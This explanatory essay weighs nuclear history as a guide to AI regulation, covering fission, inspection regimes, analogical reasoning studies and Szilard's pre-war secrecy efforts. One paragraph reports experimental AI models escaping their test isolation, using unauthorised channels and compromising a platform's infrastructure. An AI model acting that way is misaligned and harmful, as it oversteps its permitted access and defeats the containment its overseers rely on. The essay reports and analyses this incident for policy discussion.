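# Nuclear History as a Guide to Regulating AI: Reactors, the Manhattan Project and the Limits of Analogy

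## What is being compared: nuclear technology, AI and unknown capabilities

The nuclear analogy in AI policy uses the history of nuclear weapons and nuclear power to inform decisions about artificial intelligence. An analogy here is an inference from a familiar case (the source) to a less familiar one (the target), based on features the two supposedly share. A disanalogy is a difference between them that blocks a particular inference.

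J. B. Pritzker, the governor of Illinois, drew the comparison twice in September 2026. In a television interview, he put the danger of AI "on the level of nuclear weapons" (ABC News, *Gov. Pritzker*, 2026). Ten days later, Pritzker (2026) opened *March Us Toward the Summit, Not the Chasm* with President Lyndon Johnson signing the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was meant to stop more countries from acquiring the bomb. He then argued for federal AI rules modelled on an Illinois law that makes AI companies hire independent auditors every year and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

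Many others make the comparison. A candidate for UN Secretary-General made a similar appeal, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026), and some officials in Washington want a Manhattan Project for AI. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) writes that the comparison is "now ubiquitous". *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) found 43 scholarly works that draw on nuclear history or strategy for lessons about governing AI.

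Pritzker writes that AI's developers admit they still do not fully understand how fast or how deep the harm might go. This is a difficulty for his version, because the governments that signed the treaty in 1968 already knew what a bomb did from the ruins of two cities and the results of hundreds of test explosions. People had to make decisions without that knowledge a generation earlier, between the first idea of a chain reaction and the first commercial power stations. Hatz notes that several studies concentrate on the years from 1938 to 1945 largely for this reason, since scientists could see that a bomb was possible in theory but nobody had one yet.

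### Fission, reactors and bombs

When a nucleus of uranium-235 absorbs a neutron, it can split into two lighter nuclei, a process called fission. Each split releases about 200 million electronvolts of energy, tens of millions of times what a carbon atom releases when it burns. It also releases two or three neutrons, which can split other nuclei and release more neutrons. A process that sustains itself this way is called a chain reaction.

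Physicists describe the growth of a chain reaction with a multiplication factor, *k*, which is the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. One fission leads to *k*ⁿ fissions in the *n*th generation. If *k* is below 1 the reaction dies out, at exactly 1 it runs steadily, and above 1 it grows, sometimes very quickly. A kilogram of uranium-235 contains about 2.6 × 10²⁴ atoms, and if *k* were 2, about 81 doublings would reach that number. In solid metal a generation lasts roughly a hundred-millionth of a second, so all 81 would take less than a millionth of a second.

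Whether *k* reaches 1 depends largely on how many neutrons escape. Neutrons arise throughout a lump of material but escape through its surface, and volume grows faster than surface area, so a larger lump loses a smaller share of them. Fissile material, chiefly uranium-235 and plutonium-239, can sustain the chain reaction a bomb needs. Its critical mass is the smallest amount that keeps a chain reaction going in a given arrangement. For a bare sphere of nearly pure uranium-235, the critical mass is about 50 kilograms, but a surrounding shell that reflects escaping neutrons back inside cuts it severalfold.

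A reactor holds *k*, the average number of further fissions each fission causes, at 1, while a bomb pushes it well above 1 for the instant before the material blows itself apart. Most reactors also contain a moderator, such as water or graphite, which slows neutrons down because slow neutrons are much more likely to split uranium-235. With a good moderator, even natural uranium can sustain a reaction, though only about 0.7% of it is uranium-235. Operators can control the reaction because a small fraction of the neutrons, under 1%, emerge seconds or longer after the fission. This delay slows the reaction's growth enough for them to limit it with rods that absorb neutrons. A reactor can still overheat, burn and scatter radioactive material over a wide area, but its fuel cannot explode like a nuclear bomb.

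There are two ways to get bomb material. One is enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235 from 0.7% to about 90%. This is hard because the other 99.3%, uranium-238, behaves almost identically in chemical reactions and differs in mass by only about 1%, so enrichment takes enormous plants or many stages of sorting. The other is to make plutonium. Uranium-238 inside a running reactor absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239 within days. Because plutonium is a different element, chemists can separate it from the uranium. The United States took both routes at once during the war, using enriched uranium in the Hiroshima bomb and plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb. Both routes need large, conspicuous installations and a scarce raw material, which gave governments something physical to own, guard and count. The plutonium route also ties civilian power to weapons, since any uranium-fuelled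 reactor makes some plutonium as it runs.

From the first idea of a chain reaction to the first full-scale American power station took twenty-four years.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1933 | The physicist Leo Szilard, in London, conceives of a neutron chain reaction |
| December 1938 | Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, find barium in uranium they have bombarded with neutrons; Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explain it as fission |
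| August 1939 | Albert Einstein signs a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that a uranium bomb may be possible |
| March 1940 | Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, in Britain, calculate that a bomb would need only a small amount of uranium-235 |
| August 1942 | The US Army sets up the Manhattan Engineer District to build the bomb |
| 2 December 1942 | Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago runs the first reactor |
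| 16 July 1945 | The Trinity test in New Mexico, the first nuclear explosion |
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| June 1946 | Bernard Baruch presents the American plan for international control to the United Nations |
| August 1946 | President Harry Truman signs the first Atomic Energy Act |
| August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first bomb |
| December 1951 | An experimental reactor in Idaho generates usable electricity |
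| December 1953 | President Dwight Eisenhower gives his "Atoms for Peace" speech |
| August 1954 | A new Atomic Energy Act lets private companies own reactors under licence |
| July 1957 | The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) comes into force |
| December 1957 | The Shippingport power station in Pennsylvania starts up |

### AI as a general-purpose technology

According to Hatz, the most common objection to the nuclear analogy is that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military device, while AI is a general-purpose technology. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave that term its standard meaning in *General Purpose Technologies* (1995). Such a technology spreads across many sectors, keeps improving over a long period, and makes invention more productive in the industries that adopt it, a property they called innovational complementarity. Steam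 power and electricity are the textbook cases. Fission doesn't meet the first criterion well, even with its civilian uses included. It drives power stations and some ships, and it supplies isotopes to medicine and industry, but most firms have never had a direct use for it.

AI easily meets that first criterion. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) describes AI changing work in accounting, law, education, translation, advertising and software engineering, and few technologies have reached so many trades so early. Its steady improvement is just as easy to document. Complementarity takes longer to judge, because the evidence has to come from inventions and reorganisations in other industries. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, Kishtainy (2025) thinks AI probably qualifies, partly because it offers new ways of coming up with ideas, but he calls its contribution to productivity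 so far modest. A modest early contribution is weak evidence against AI qualifying. Kishtainy cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam's gains to the British economy came only after 1830, decades into the Industrial Revolution. The gains were delayed because steam-powered sectors were at first a small part of the economy and firms had to move workers into factories before they saw the full benefit.

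The classification matters to a regulator because users decide much of what a general-purpose technology is for. An official in 1946 could list what an atomic bomb does, but nobody can write the equivalent list for AI, and some writers conclude that it resembles steam more than the bomb. Makrehchi would use the Industrial Revolution as the comparison for AI's economic effects and nuclear technology as the comparison for its worst outcomes. He sees the likeness to nuclear technology in consequences rather than physics, and even there he sees a large gap. Fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, while an AI model can spread cheaply once its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, are public. At that stage, AI lacks the physical bottleneck that made early nuclear control feasible.

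### Three senses of "unknown capabilities"

A capability is something an AI system can do, whether or not its makers intended it or have tested for it. It can be unknown because the system does not exist yet, because the system exists but nobody has noticed it, or because the available tests cannot detect it. People who say that AI's capabilities are unknown often switch between these meanings, which call for different responses.

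The capabilities of AI systems that do not exist yet are hard to predict. In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles meant to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. People find most of them easy. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, solved about 5% of them when prompted directly for the answers. That December the organisers of the ARC Prize, a competition built on the puzzles, announced that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7%. One benchmark is weak evidence for any general claim, and a regulator cannot infer from a high puzzle score what a model will do in a hospital or a power grid. Still, a rule written in May 2024 on the assumption that models could not handle such puzzles would have needed rewriting by the end of the year.

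The same test also shows how an ability can go unnoticed in a finished system. The organisers reported that o3 scored 75.7% with limited computation and 87.5% when the same model used about 172 times as much. An evaluator limited to the smaller amount would have underestimated what the model could do, and evaluators can never be sure that they have used enough. Abilities can go unnoticed in this way because developers train a model on huge amounts of data and then find out by experiment what it has learned, rather than programming each skill. Makrehchi lists this opacity among the risks of AI, along with the "unknown unknowns" it produces.

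La Nación's *La IA, un poder que exige un marco común* reports that during internal security tests in July 2026, experimental OpenAI models got around the barriers meant to isolate them, communicated through unauthorised channels and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was testing for skill at hacking, so hacking alone should not have surprised it. The design of the test less easily explains the unauthorised communication. La Nación sensibly cautions that such episodes show only that people find the machines' behaviour hard to anticipate, not that the machines have acquired a will of their own. UN Secretary-General António Guterres raised the same concern about unpredictability at a summit in Barbados. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* quotes him as saying that systems had behaved in ways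 "even their developers did not always anticipate".

The tests used to measure AI capabilities also have an upper limit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It gives the model tasks of varying length, fits a curve to the successes and failures, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The method needs failures, because when a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the crossing point lies somewhere beyond the data. In May 2026, METR said in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and it gave the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours". That estimate is a minimum, and METR's tasks could not establish how much better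 the model is.

More thorough testing would uncover some of the hidden abilities, and longer tasks would raise METR's ceiling, but neither would help much with systems that nobody has trained yet. For those, regulators have only forecasts. The physicists of 1939 also relied on forecasts, but they could calculate from known properties of uranium. AI has no comparably settled theory for working out what the next model will be able to do. Makrehchi points out that scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used in training it, still predict performance with reasonable accuracy. But regulators can't tell from predicted average performance alone which particular skills will appear, and a safety rule has to name those skills.

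### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the regulator's problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in the life of a technology, society can change it easily but does not know enough about its effects to know what to change. By the time the effects are plain, change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming", because firms, workers and whole industries have arranged themselves around the technology. The rebuilding that Kishtainy describes for steam and electricity was part of the same process, because the factories that finally made steam profitable also made it costly to give up. Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve this. He advised decision-makers to assume they would be wrong about something and to prefer choices they could reverse cheaply.

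Makrehchi is more relaxed about the long run. He argues that disruptive technologies have always become governable in the end through new norms and institutions, and he counts nuclear weapons among them because ordinary life went on under deterrence and treaties. That is fair as history, but the argument depends heavily on "in the end". It offers little to an official who has to decide this year, and with nuclear weapons the outcome was far from certain for several decades.

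AI also fits poorly with the dilemma's assumption that knowledge of a technology's effects arrives at about the same time as widespread use. The wartime bomb programme kept its product in government hands from the start, so officials could learn about it before anyone else had it. Gibbons quotes two analysts who find nothing in the nuclear world like "the public release of a generally usable, improvable, and potentially transformative capability". A company can release a new model to millions of people within days, while evaluators are still working out what it can do. People may then come to depend on the model before its effects are known, and the period when changes are easy could be very short. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the same summit that "the horse has already bolted from the stables", though she held that governments willing to legislate could still rein in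 the concentration of power.

Compulsory testing can reveal some of AI's unknown capabilities. CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* reports that Pritzker's proposals for the incoming Congress include federal requirements for AI risk assessment, testing and monitoring, and that the United States has no comprehensive federal framework for AI. Such requirements would help most with abilities that already exist and that a determined tester could find. They would help less with abilities that the available tests can't detect, so a law that bases its thresholds on today's tests would need a provision for replacing those tests.

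## How policymakers reason by analogy, and how well it works

If governments make AI companies test their models, someone has to check the results, and many writers look to nuclear power for an example. Hatz finds that researchers on domestic AI safety often study the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors. Several of them want a single outside body to oversee AI, and the simplest version of their argument is that AI needs an inspectorate because nuclear power has one.

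An argument by analogy has a source, a target, a mapping and an inference. Here the source is nuclear power and the target is AI. The mapping pairs the developer with the plant operator, the model with the reactor, a dangerous failure with a meltdown and an evaluator with the inspector. The inference applies a claim about the source to the target, in this case that outside inspection prevents accidents. The argument also needs a premise that people rarely state, that inspection made reactors safer.

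Nuclear power and AI share many features, but a shared feature supports the inference only if inspection works because of it.

| Feature | Nuclear power | AI | Does the inference depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents harm people outside the company | Yes | Yes, for the most serious risks | Yes |
| Inspectors can find what they have to inspect | Yes; the United States has fewer than a hundred commercial reactors | At the largest developers, but not once a model's weights are public | Yes |
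| Inspectors can recognise an unsafe system | Largely, from known ways that reactors fail | Only for dangers they know how to test | Yes |
| The system stays much the same between visits | Largely | No; developers update models and users adapt them | Yes |
| Some of its creators warned the public about it | Yes | Yes | No |
| It began in a weapons programme | Yes | No | No |

Nuclear and AI inspections differ most in how well inspectors can recognise danger. An NRC inspector compares a plant with the conditions of its licence, and engineers can trace those conditions to known kinds of failure. AI evaluators have no comparable set of conditions. The comparison therefore supports only the conclusion that outsiders should inspect the largest developers for dangers that someone knows how to test. It gives no reason to think that a model that passes is safe. Most of the researchers Hatz reviews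 would adapt the nuclear arrangement rather than copy it. Some would have private auditors check a company's management and security but leave the most safety-critical evaluations to public bodies.

### What leaders use analogies for

In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong argues that historical analogies help leaders reach decisions. Sceptics hold that leaders decide first and then look for a comparison to justify the decision. Khong's evidence comes from interviews with senior officials and declassified documents on the American decision to fight in Vietnam. The book lists six tasks for which leaders use analogies: defining the situation, judging what is at stake, finding a course of action, estimating whether an option will succeed, deciding whether it is morally right and looking for its dangers.

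Khong traces the Vietnam decisions mainly to comparisons with the Korean War, the 1938 Munich agreement that gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia, and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. President Johnson's advisers took from Korea a description of the problem (aggression by a communist neighbour), a remedy (American troops) and a forecast (it would work). They also took a warning that China might intervene, as it had in Korea when American forces approached its border. Khong uses this warning to explain why Johnson escalated gradually instead of ordering the heavier bombing that some of his generals wanted. This is the best evidence against the sceptics, since a president who needed only an excuse for war would have had little reason to heed the warning.

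At least one official, Under Secretary of State George Ball, did examine the comparison with the Korean War. In October 1964 he wrote a long memorandum arguing that South Vietnam, unlike South Korea in that war, lacked United Nations backing, a stable government and an army willing to fight. He thought the French experience in Indochina was the better guide, but he persuaded almost none of his colleagues.

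People can also pick up an analogy from details that have no bearing on the decision. Gilovich (1981), in *Seeing the past in the present*, gave 42 political science undergraduates a hypothetical crisis in which an aggressive neighbour threatened a small democracy, and asked what the United States should do. In one version, refugees fled in boxcars and officials held their briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. In the other, refugees fled in small boats and the briefing was in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the secretary of state during the Vietnam War. Students who read the version with echoes of the 1930s recommended stronger intervention. In two companion studies, 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated hypothetical players more highly when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a professional in the same position. The experiments show that irrelevant cues can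 sway a judgement, but the groups were small and the students would never answer for the result, so they are little guide to how far such cues would sway a cabinet.

### Likenesses, differences and presumptions

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught officials at Harvard how to use history, proposed a routine for catching such errors. The official first sorts beliefs about the present problem into known, unclear and presumed. When someone offers a comparison, the official lists the similarities and differences between the past case and the present one before anyone discusses what to do. One of the book's main examples is the American swine flu programme of 1976.

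In February of that year a young army recruit at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of influenza. Laboratories found a virus related to one that circulates in pigs, and scientists believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed more than half a million Americans. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole population. More than 40 million people received the vaccine that autumn, but the epidemic never came. The government halted the programme in December after some recipients developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis.

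Officials knew in March that the virus could pass from person to person, because it had infected other soldiers at the base. They didn't know whether it could spread outside a crowded barracks, and nobody had yet found it doing so. They presumed it would return the next winter and might kill on the scale of 1918. The outbreak resembled 1918 in the type of virus and the death of a healthy young man. Among other differences, doctors in 1918 had no flu vaccine and no antibiotics for the pneumonia that killed many flu patients, and a world war was moving infected troops between continents.

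With these lists, officials might have noticed that they were making two decisions. The evidence supported manufacturing a vaccine but did not settle whether to inject people before the virus reappeared. Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the government's advisory panel, came close to this when he asked what new information would justify moving from stockpiling to vaccination. Neustadt and May generalized his question, arguing that before acting on a presumption, officials should ask what new evidence would change their minds. To apply this test, an official who presumes that AI will follow the nuclear path would have to name something that AI developers might do, or fail to do, that would count against the presumption.

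The routine is sensible, but Neustadt and May support it with case studies rather than experiments. Ball's memorandum is a reason for caution, since he listed the differences well and his colleagues went ahead anyway.

### Experiments with structured analogies

Forecasting researchers Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong have tested a similar routine. They suspected that people who forecast by analogy stop looking once they find a comparison that supports their view. Their 2004 working paper, *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, gives an example from environmental regulation. The US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine, after comparing the site with Milford Haven in Wales. Its officials thought Milford Haven was the most similar site and considered no others, although it had not operated long enough to provide evidence of safety. In 1996 a supertanker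 ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil. A regulator who compares one young technology with another can easily make the same mistake.

*Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) is the final report of the experiment. The researchers wrote short descriptions of eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a quarrel between two countries over a dam, and disguised them where necessary. Each description came with three to six possible outcomes. Some experts chose the outcome they expected. Others listed as many analogies as they could, rated each one's similarity to the conflict from 0 to 10, and matched its outcome to one of the options. For these experts, the researchers used the outcome of the analogy rated most similar as the forecast.

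Guessing would have been right 28% of the time. Averaged over the eight conflicts, experts using unaided judgement were right 32% of the time (106 forecasts), and forecasts from structured analogies were right 46% of the time (97 forecasts). Accuracy reached 60% among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Collaboration made no difference.

This evidence is encouraging but fragile. Structured analogies did better than unaided judgement in seven of the eight conflicts, but much of the lead came from the dam dispute, where they were right 92% of the time and unaided judgement 50%. Without that conflict, the averages would be 39% and 29%. Green and Armstrong used a permutation test to check whether the lead could be luck. If the two methods were equally good, the gap in each conflict could as easily have favoured either one, giving 2⁸ = 256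 equally likely patterns. Structured analogies lead by at least the observed amount in only 11 of these, so the reported probability is 11/256, or 0.04. Also counting equally large leads for unaided judgement would double it to about 0.09. Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the methods at random, so differences between the experts may explain part of the gap.

Forecasts of government policies, which are closer to what a regulator needs, have shown smaller gains. In *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014) asked 55 experts to predict the results of two programmes in a European country, one that subsidised laptops for students and one that trained parents in internet safety. A simplified version of structured analogies improved accuracy by 8.4% over unaided judgement. The Delphi method, in which experts revise anonymous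 forecasts after seeing a summary of everyone's, improved it by 27%. Five experts who met to compare their analogies and agree on a forecast did best, with an improvement of 54.4%. This result comes from only one group, but it conflicts with Green and Armstrong's finding that collaboration does not help.

A 2011 Manchester doctoral thesis, *Forecasting the Effectiveness of Policy Implementation Strategies*, casts doubt on another of their findings, because the number of analogies experts recalled did not seem to affect accuracy. Litsa, Petropoulos and Nikolopoulos (2012) judged structured analogies useful for forecasting a scheme to replace old air conditioners, but every method they tried produced large errors.

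Strikes, takeovers and subsidy schemes are common enough that an expert may have seen several. Someone forecasting the effects of AI has far fewer cases to list and no agreed set of outcomes to choose from. The routine would probably still help, if only because people using it have to look for a second comparison, but they shouldn't expect the accuracy that Green and Armstrong measured.

### The range of analogies for AI

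In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI. He sorted them by whether they describe what AI is (a brain, a black box), how it works (an evolutionary process, autocomplete), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal), what they use it for (a judge, a weapon) or its side effects (a pollutant). Officials who think of AI as a strategic asset like nuclear weapons worry about proliferation and races between states. Those who think of it as the new electricity are more likely to worry about industry and inequality. Those who call it a product turn to product safety law, which Maas thinks can miss harms to fundamental rights and risks that arise during development.

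Lawyers already argue in court over which analogy fits. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called the models "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of their work. Critics of this description compare a model to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture and keeps no copy. A judge who accepts the collage comparison will probably find infringement, while one who accepts the inspector comparison may find fair use.

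It is less clear how far a metaphor can move public opinion. The Institute for Law & AI survey describes a 2011 experiment in which some people read about crime as a "beast" and others as a "virus". Most people in both groups favoured law-and-order responses, though the majority was smaller in the "virus" group, which put more weight on policies like those used in public health.

In *Narrative Frames*, Stone (2026) interprets the experimental literature as showing that metaphors are highly persuasive, particularly on complex and unfamiliar subjects such as AI. That may be right, since most people have firmer views on crime than on AI. Stone's own system of 49 categories for sorting metaphors does not test the claim.

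Hatz looks only at the nuclear comparison. The 43 works in the review fall into four groups: the early years of nuclear technology, international security and strategy, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Many of the works on institutions discuss an "IAEA for AI", modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Hatz included only works that engage with a nuclear case or theory and make recommendations for AI. Writers who studied the comparison and abandoned it would seldom meet these criteria, so the review is better evidence of how people use the analogy than of how often it misleads them.

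### Which uses survive a false mapping

Critics usually attack the nuclear analogy by pointing out that AI, unlike nuclear technology, is software, is led by private companies and changes quickly. Hatz answers that these differences count mainly against copying nuclear policies directly, and that supplying concepts, warning against approaches that failed and making bolder options respectable require much less similarity. One way to test this defence is to suppose that AI resembles nuclear technology in none of the ways that matter, and see which of these three uses remain.

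The nuclear analogy is most reliable as evidence that governments will consider bold policies. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to consider international control of atomic energy, and governments discussed such plans seriously for several years. Whatever AI turns out to be like, this history shows that great powers have been willing to discuss giving up control of a powerful technology. It does not show that they should give it up. In the same period, serious people also proposed attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb, and knowing that both ideas were proposed does not help policymakers choose between them.

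Nuclear concepts partly carry over to AI. Hatz's example is a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who adapted mutual assured destruction, the condition in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. In their version, "mutual assured AI malfunction", states hold back from a bid for dominance through superintelligence because rivals could attack the infrastructure it depends on. Analysts can use the term to ask whether such a balance exists, but they cannot assume that it would be stable. Nuclear deterrence relied on particular facts, such as submarines that could survive a first strike and retaliate. If AI has nothing equivalent, analysts cannot use the nuclear case to predict stability.

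Differences between nuclear history and AI weaken warnings more than Hatz allows. Hatz argues that these differences are what make a warning useful, since they can show that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is worth knowing, but researchers learn it by studying AI and rejecting the analogy. Most warnings take the form "this failed then, so it will fail now", which holds only if the same cause is present again. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, describes how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project. According to Hatz, Ord infers that rival AI teams would stay close behind even a very secure leader, so developers should not leave safety work until the end. The advice may well be good, but the argument for it holds only if ideas about AI leak as easily as ideas about the bomb did. The swine flu programme also began with a warning from history,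 and acting on it did harm.

So an analogy with a false mapping can suggest options and questions, but it can't support forecasts. This is a serious limit if Khong is right that leaders use analogies to define a situation and predict which option will succeed, because both tasks need a sound mapping. Hatz's defence works better for researchers, who have time to check the mapping, than for a government in a crisis.

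### A single case, hindsight and the choice of period

Even when an analogy is sound, a single case is very little to reason from. Green and Armstrong describe how the psychologist Daniel Kahneman helped design a school curriculum in Israel. His colleagues predicted that they would need 18 to 30 months to prepare a proposal. Kahneman then asked the most experienced of them to think of similar projects. The man recalled that about 40% of those teams had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years, and their own project ended up taking eight. He could correct the forecast because he remembered many projects, whereas the nuclear age has had only one Non-Proliferation Treaty and one war in which anyone used nuclear weapons, so nobody can say how often events would turn out as they did.

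Ord treats the wartime attempts by the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union to build a bomb as something of a natural experiment that shows which obstacles were hardest. The five programmes offer reasonable evidence about how to build a bomb, though they were not independent. Britain sent its findings to the United States, and Soviet spies stole from both. The comparison is much less useful for regulation, because the countries that tried to control the bomb were mostly parties to the same negotiations.

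Ord qualifies his own comparison by pointing out that the world of 2022 was not on the brink of total war, that technologies such as AI are not themselves weapons, and that companies might take the place of national programmes. He adds that chance matters so much in developing a technology that even a close repeat of the 1940s could end differently. He recommends reading the history as "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land" rather than as a map. That is good advice, but "nearby" assumes that the two cases are similar, which critics of the analogy doubt.

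Hindsight makes the single case look more instructive than it was. The psychologists Fischhoff and Beyth found that people who know how an event turned out generally cannot tell how much that knowledge has changed their judgement. In Neustadt and May's example, Ford's decision would have looked like foresight if swine flu had spread in the winter of 1976. A fair criticism of it can therefore use only what his advisers could have known in March.

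The lessons drawn from history also depend on when the account ends. An observer in 1945 could reasonably have concluded that enriching uranium takes some of the largest factories ever built, because American engineers had tried centrifuges and abandoned them. Ord notes that after the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States got centrifuges working with existing engineering techniques, and that centrifuges became about 50 times more efficient than the other methods. Anyone who had based a system of control on the size of the wartime plants would have had to revise it.

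Advocates can also choose which part of nuclear history to cite. Hatz observes that earlier studies tended to draw on the 1940s, while more recent ones often turn to reactor regulation, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and arms control. He suggests that AI is developing so fast that the most relevant period may change before researchers have finished studying it. A less charitable explanation is that writers choose the period that supports the policy they want. They can cite 1940 for secrecy, 1942 for a crash programme, 1946 for international control, 1953 for shared benefits and 1954 for licensed private industry.

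Asking Alexander's question gives some protection against this. Advocates who rely on one of these dates could state which features of AI today match it, and what would have to change for them to drop the comparison.

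## The physicists who tried to keep fission secret, 1933 to 1940

The 1940 example that advocates of secrecy cite came at the end of a seven-year campaign that mostly failed. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected power from the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". He was right about the reactions he knew, which used far more energy than they released. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Nazi Germany for London, read about the speech and began looking for an exception. He soon thought of one that could work in principle, a chain reaction in an element that emitted two neutrons for each one it absorbed.

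### A patent on an unknown reaction

Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), quotes Szilard's warning of explosives "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs". Katja Grace later studied Szilard's efforts for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI. The historian Alex Wellerstein told her, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), that a secret military patent would force officials to examine the idea, and that Szilard hoped they would then pay for research. Grace was less sure of his purpose. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which lists her conclusions, he may have wanted to conceal the idea or to alert the military, and the patent did neither.

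The officials had good reason to ignore Szilard, because nobody knew of a reaction that would do what his patent required. He pictured atoms shedding a neutron or two, not splitting in half, and he planned to start with iridium, which is fifteen places from uranium in the periodic table. Wellerstein calls him half crank and half visionary.

In 1935 Szilard proposed to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. He predicted that many people would think it too early to act until it was too late, which is close to the dilemma Collingridge described 45 years later. British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind. They also suspected him of wanting money from the patent and disliked secrecy on principle. Physics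 World's *Leo Szilard* reports that he was later glad not to have pursued the search in Britain, because it might have given Germany the bomb first.

### One number and two laboratories

News of fission reached New York, where Szilard now lived, in January 1939. It made a chain reaction an obvious idea, and Ord notes that Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of it independently within about a week. Nobody yet knew how many neutrons each fission released. If it was two, half of them would have to split another nucleus to keep the reaction going.

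Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia University from Fascist Italy, thought the number was probably too low. When Szilard asked him to keep the work quiet, he answered "Nuts!" As Szilard told it, Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10%, and their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% was not remote if they might die of it. Szilard later said that he and Fermi had both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard thought it meant preparing for the danger until experiments ruled it out.

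Szilard also wrote a tentative letter to Joliot-Curie in Paris on 2 February. He explained that he was writing only so that Joliot-Curie would understand a cable he might send later, and that he hoped the precaution was unnecessary. Fermi wrote to Paris two days after Szilard and mentioned that he was working on fission, so the French now knew they had a competitor. Fermi did not bring up secrecy, and when weeks passed without a cable, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the plan.

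On 18 March, Joliot-Curie, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. Two teams at Columbia had just found the same thing. Szilard had paid for his experiment with borrowed money, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US Energy Department biography. He wrote that the result left him in little doubt that "the world was headed for grief". German troops had marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia on 15 March. The Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, but Szilard and Edward Teller persuaded Fermi to ask the journal to hold them. Fermi hated the idea and gave way only because he was outvoted.

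When the French paper appeared, Fermi thought there was nothing left to hide. Szilard pointed out that the French had not yet published the number of neutrons per fission. He also thought Joliot-Curie would have to join them eventually, because Columbia could read his results while he could not read Columbia's.

On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, a friend of Halban, cabled a plan to Paris. Authors would still send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing, and laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two leading British physicists agreed and expected *Nature* to cooperate. A group in Washington promised to hold back its papers, and the organisers brought in the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly every important American physics paper.

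The French called the plan very reasonable but too late, because an American news service had reported in February that the Washington group had seen neutrons from uranium. Szilard replied that these were only the delayed neutrons that emerge seconds after fission and that reporting them did no harm, but Joliot-Curie cabled back that he would publish.

Weart reconstructs the French team's reasons for publishing. Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of scientists. He and his colleagues also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. They wanted to develop nuclear power and expected to raise money more easily if they published first. They thought a bomb was many years away, since physicists still imagined one made of tons of natural uranium.

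In a letter of 19 April, Joliot-Curie accepted an agreement in principle but said it would have to cover every laboratory that might take up the question. Weart finds that Paris and Columbia were then the only places doing this kind of experiment. Those two laboratories could have kept the number secret for a while, but the French refused, partly because they thought they had many more rivals than they did.

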